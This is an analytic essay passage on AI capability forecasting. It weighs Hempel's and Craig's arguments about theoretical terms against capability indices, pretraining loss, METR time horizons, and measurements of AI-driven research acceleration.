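The history of MMLU, a test of academic subjects, supports premise 1. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 had the best score, 43.9%, when the test came out in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. A forecaster who had plotted these scores could therefore project almost no further improvement on the test.

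Premise 3 is false for some forecasts. An investor can project a company's revenue from its past revenue without mentioning abilities. But someone who asks whether the models of 2028 will be able to run a chemistry laboratory may have no past scores on that task to extrapolate from. Someone who predicts only that models will be better by then can still be asked what they will be better at, and the answer "most things" is a claim about general ability.

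### Whether science could drop such terms

In *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), Carl Hempel examined an argument that science never needs terms for things nobody can observe, such as electrons. Suppose a theory holds that every model scoring above 80% on olympiad problems has strong mathematical ability, and that every model with strong mathematical ability scores above 70% in linear algebra. It follows that models scoring above 80% on the first test score above 70% on the second, and we can state this without mentioning ability. By this argument, an ability term that connects observations can be replaced by a direct connection between them, and one that connects none is useless.

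The logician William Craig had proved in 1953 that such a replacement is always possible for strict deductions. If a computer could list a theory's axioms, and we divide the theory's vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms, then there is another theory that uses only the observational terms and has exactly the same observational consequences. To construct it, a computer lists everything that follows from the original theory, and the statements without theoretical terms become the new axioms. Craig writes the *n*th statement out *n* times, joined by "and", so that a computer can check whether a given sentence is an axiom by counting the repetitions and running the list that far.

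Craig's replacement theory usually has infinitely many axioms and does not explain why they belong together. Hempel's more important reply was that it cannot replace the original theory in induction, where evidence makes a conclusion probable but not certain. His example was white phosphorus, which smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and in ether, burns the skin and catches fire at about 30°C. Suppose we know only these facts and treat "white phosphorus" as a theoretical term. None of the observable properties follows logically from the others, since other substances may smell of garlic too, so Craig's theory does not connect them. Yet a chemist who found a substance with the first four properties would reasonably conclude that it was probably white phosphorus and would catch fire at about 30°C.

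Nearly all benchmark evidence is probabilistic in this way. A model that does well in mathematics, coding and law is probably capable in general, and so will probably do well in medicine. A skeptic can answer that, with enough data, a statistician could predict medical scores directly from the other three, without a term for general ability. Hempel's reply therefore shows why ability terms are useful when data on a new task are scarce, but it doesn't prove that forecasters must have them.

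### What a shared scale saves

If testers run 100 models on 40 benchmarks, they get 4,000 scores. A capability index like the one Epoch AI publishes summarizes them with 180 numbers, which are a capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. A statistician who wanted to avoid ability terms could instead fit a line to predict each benchmark from each of the others. That would take 40 × 39, or 1,560, lines with two numbers each, for a total of 3,120 numbers.

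The saving is larger when a new test appears. A 41st benchmark requires 80 new lines but adds only two numbers to the index, which testers can estimate from a few models' scores. Suppose a model with a capability of 140 scores 27% on the new test and one with 160 scores 73%. On the index's S-shaped curve, the test then has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, so a model with a capability of 170 should score about 88%, even though nobody has run that model on the test.

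The summary loses some information, as the errors in Ho and colleagues' predictions of hidden scores showed. A good summary also doesn't show that a single ability lies behind the scores. The total of the five unrelated skills in the earlier example would summarize scores just as well. A model's release date is also a single number that helps to predict its scores, and it requires no testing. But in Zhu's data, scores on other benchmarks predicted practical work much better than date and size did, so a measure built from scores adds information that the release date doesn't provide.

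### How well the forecasts have done

Researchers usually find out how performance grows with computing power by training a series of ever larger models, which is expensive. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto avoided this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) by using about 100 existing models. The difficulty was that some developers get much more out of the same computing power than others. They dealt with it by putting capability between computing power and scores:

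capability = *a* + *b* × log(computing power)

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* × capability + *v*))

The numbers *a* and *b* differ between model families, such as Meta's Llama, while *w* and *v* depend only on the task. Capability here can have several dimensions. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis to extract them from standard benchmarks, and three dimensions covered about 97% of the variation.

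They then fitted the second formula to weaker models and used it to predict the results of stronger ones. GPT-4's results on agent tasks, for example, were close to those predicted from its scores on simpler tests. This is the kind of work Hempel thought theoretical terms were for, because the concept of capability lets researchers use evidence from one family of models to make predictions about another. But weaker models had already tried the tasks in question, so the predictions didn't test the hardest case, which is a task with no scores at all.

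Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on past data in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from release date or computing power. Others first predicted a general measure, either the first principal component or a rating based on people's votes between chatbots, and then used it to predict the score. For their published forecasts, they used release date to predict the rating and the rating to predict the score. They expected the best agents to reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the start of 2026. The best published score by then was about 81%, from Claude Opus 4.5. An error of six points is small for a forecast made nearly a year ahead, but this is only one forecast.

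A capability scale can also make a large forecasting error easier to interpret. Suppose a forecaster expects the best score on a test to be 30% by the end of the year, and it is actually 90%. If the test has a slope of 0.2, that gap is about 15 points of capability, or 13 months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for reasoning models. An error of 13 months is serious, but it is easier to learn from than an error of 60 percentage points, because most of those 60 points come from the steep middle of the curve, where small gains in capability raise the score a lot.

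### Comparing rates of progress

A common scale also lets forecasters ask whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares the index's speed-up in April 2024 with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. METR later estimated a near-doubling for Anthropic since October 2025, but this estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3-fold to 3-fold and reports that METR thought most of the gain probably came from AI systems doing AI research.

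The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If so, its models might keep improving at the new pace without speeding up further, whereas models that speed up research could keep accelerating their own improvement.

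This disagreement would be hard to state using only separate benchmark scores, and neither those scores nor the index settles it. Outsiders also lack much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

Company policy now depends on such comparisons. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company crosses when overall capabilities progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. If Anthropic measures that progress with an index, the threshold depends on the assumption that every point on the index represents the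 same amount of progress, which is the index's weakest assumption.

### Pretraining loss as an alternative

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different general measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the best way to follow progress is to measure how well a model predicts, because the intelligence developers harness comes mostly from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge body of data. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not to cross one until they can better understand and monitor their models.

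In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. The average is the loss, and lower is better. A model that gave two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 would have a loss of (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04.

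overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are averages per token, as in Raschka's example, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a 37% chance, GPT-4 40% and the later model 47%. Small differences in loss can thus go with very large differences in what models do. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

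Loss has some of the properties that premise 3 requires. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the advantages Pachocki sees in it: it sums up broad capability in one number, saturates less easily than benchmarks, may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. But loss is also a score on a fixed test. OpenAI measures it on material from its own codebase that it kept out of training, so calling it a measure of intelligence is also an ability-level reading of a test score.

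Pretraining loss isn't easy to forecast with, either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. OpenAI's models would get from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 to 0.70 in under five months at the new rate, but in almost three years at the old rate. METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index, so a given drop in loss doesn't always correspond to the same rise in capability.

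Some of the change in loss might come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, but adds that losses are hard to compare between model families because they divide text into tokens differently. He also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This is a serious problem for the pragmatic argument, because a forecast of loss is of little use until forecasters can translate it into tasks.

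### Equal loss and unequal capability

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and published Anthropic's own curve. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 both report the comparison that Kaplan makes, which uses OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

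| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large enough that, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 where GPT-4o scored 50%, o3 would score about 90%. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, so a limit on loss could have stopped it while allowing the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had equal losses of 0.279 but different index scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do, but not the most.

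The two measures agree closely over a longer period. 机器之心 gives both figures for ten Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to an unreleased model of November 2026, and the correlation between them is −0.98 (negative because lower loss is better). Among the four OpenAI models in the table, the correlation is close to zero. As with pairs of benchmarks, a wide range of model generations produces a strong correlation, which may not help in comparing particular models.

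Loss and the index may measure different things. Zhang and colleagues found that the base models that best predicted recent web text tended to do best on benchmarks after equal preparation. Loss may therefore be a good guide to what a model could learn to do, and the index a better guide to what it can do now. An early warning during training could use loss, but a policy about releasing a finished model needs the index.

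Kaplan's other objections are about incentives. According to 机器之心, a developer facing a limit on loss could make a model's loss look worse with almost no sacrifice, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, but to lower its index score, the developer would have to make a worse product or lie. A limit on pretraining alone could also push developers toward smaller models with heavier, and possibly less safe, reinforcement learning.

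The first objection holds for a limit, because developers then want to look weak. In advertising they want to look strong, and an index is easier to game because they can train for the formats of its benchmarks. Anthropic's version is also hard to check. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Kaplan supports placing independent auditors inside the companies, which would help with both problems.

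### Human time as the unit

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, uses a unit that is easier to understand than loss or index points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task length by how long a human expert takes. A forecaster can explain "tasks that take a person four hours" to anyone, but not "a capability of 155".

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines whether the same proportional increase in time horizon reflects the same improvement anywhere on the scale. METR's usual method assumes that each doubling of the time a software task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except that tasks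 taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Their version predicted held-out results better on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of GPT-4's era, so the correction matters little for the strongest systems they studied. They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of software ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

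Nguyen and Fithian suggest five checks for any such unit: whether the tasks represent real ones, whether one number for difficulty and one for ability are enough, whether the unit has a clear and consistent meaning, whether it predicts success, and whether equal steps mean the same thing everywhere. They test only the last two. The human completion times also have problems, because METR had to use an expert's value for 29% of the tasks. No one knows whether the pattern will continue beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks available.

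A horizon is also weaker evidence of endurance than it seems. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task without a fatal mistake, but only a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one. It will succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. If every task carried the same risk, the second figure would be 25%. The agent's hourly risk is constant within each task, but it seems to become more reliable after the first hour because the longer tasks it completes are mostly easy.

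In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that horizon curves can't in general distinguish between these explanations, and proposes running each task more than once. If the risk is constant within each task, the chance that two one-hour runs both succeed equals the chance that one two-hour run does, again 41% in the example. The two short runs are less likely to both succeed than the long run is if the risk falls during a task, and more likely if it rises. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model in METR's data. Five leading models in an older release showed signs of a rising risk, but only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and human time may just be a loose measure of how hard those tasks are.

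### Narrow forecasts and causes

Critics can accept that forecasters need something that outlasts a benchmark and still prefer several narrow measures to a single general one. METR's own work gives them some support. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons in software and research had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024, but warns that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found the time a task takes humans to be a poor predictor of AI success in understanding video, and that other researchers found the same across a wide range of paid work.

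The contrast is sharper for work that a computer can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who had assumed that judgment would improve as fast as coding would have been wrong.

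Forecasters can sometimes do without ability terms. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee them, and how the company uses its computing power. For someone worried about AI improving itself, the share of research that AI does is more relevant than any test score.

Narrow measures work best for tasks with past results. For a task that nobody has tried, a general measure can at least give a starting estimate, with wide uncertainty, which a handful of real results should then quickly replace. In Zhu's data, three factors predicted scores little better than a single average did, so the choice of measure often matters little for familiar benchmarks.

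The deeper objection is that a term can be useful without naming anything real. Insurers predict accidents from a driver's postcode, but moving house doesn't make anyone a better driver. Hempel's argument supports using ability terms in predictions, but those predictions can work well even if the ability is only a summary of performance.

Some forecasts depend on what a benchmark score represents. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI progress could drive further progress, and describes a loop in which a higher index score leads to more research labor, then more total research effort, and then a still higher score. The loop makes sense only if the score reflects whatever enables the models to do research, which could be a single ability or many skills that improve together. If a developer raised the score ten points by drilling a model on multiple-choice questions,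 research labor wouldn't increase.
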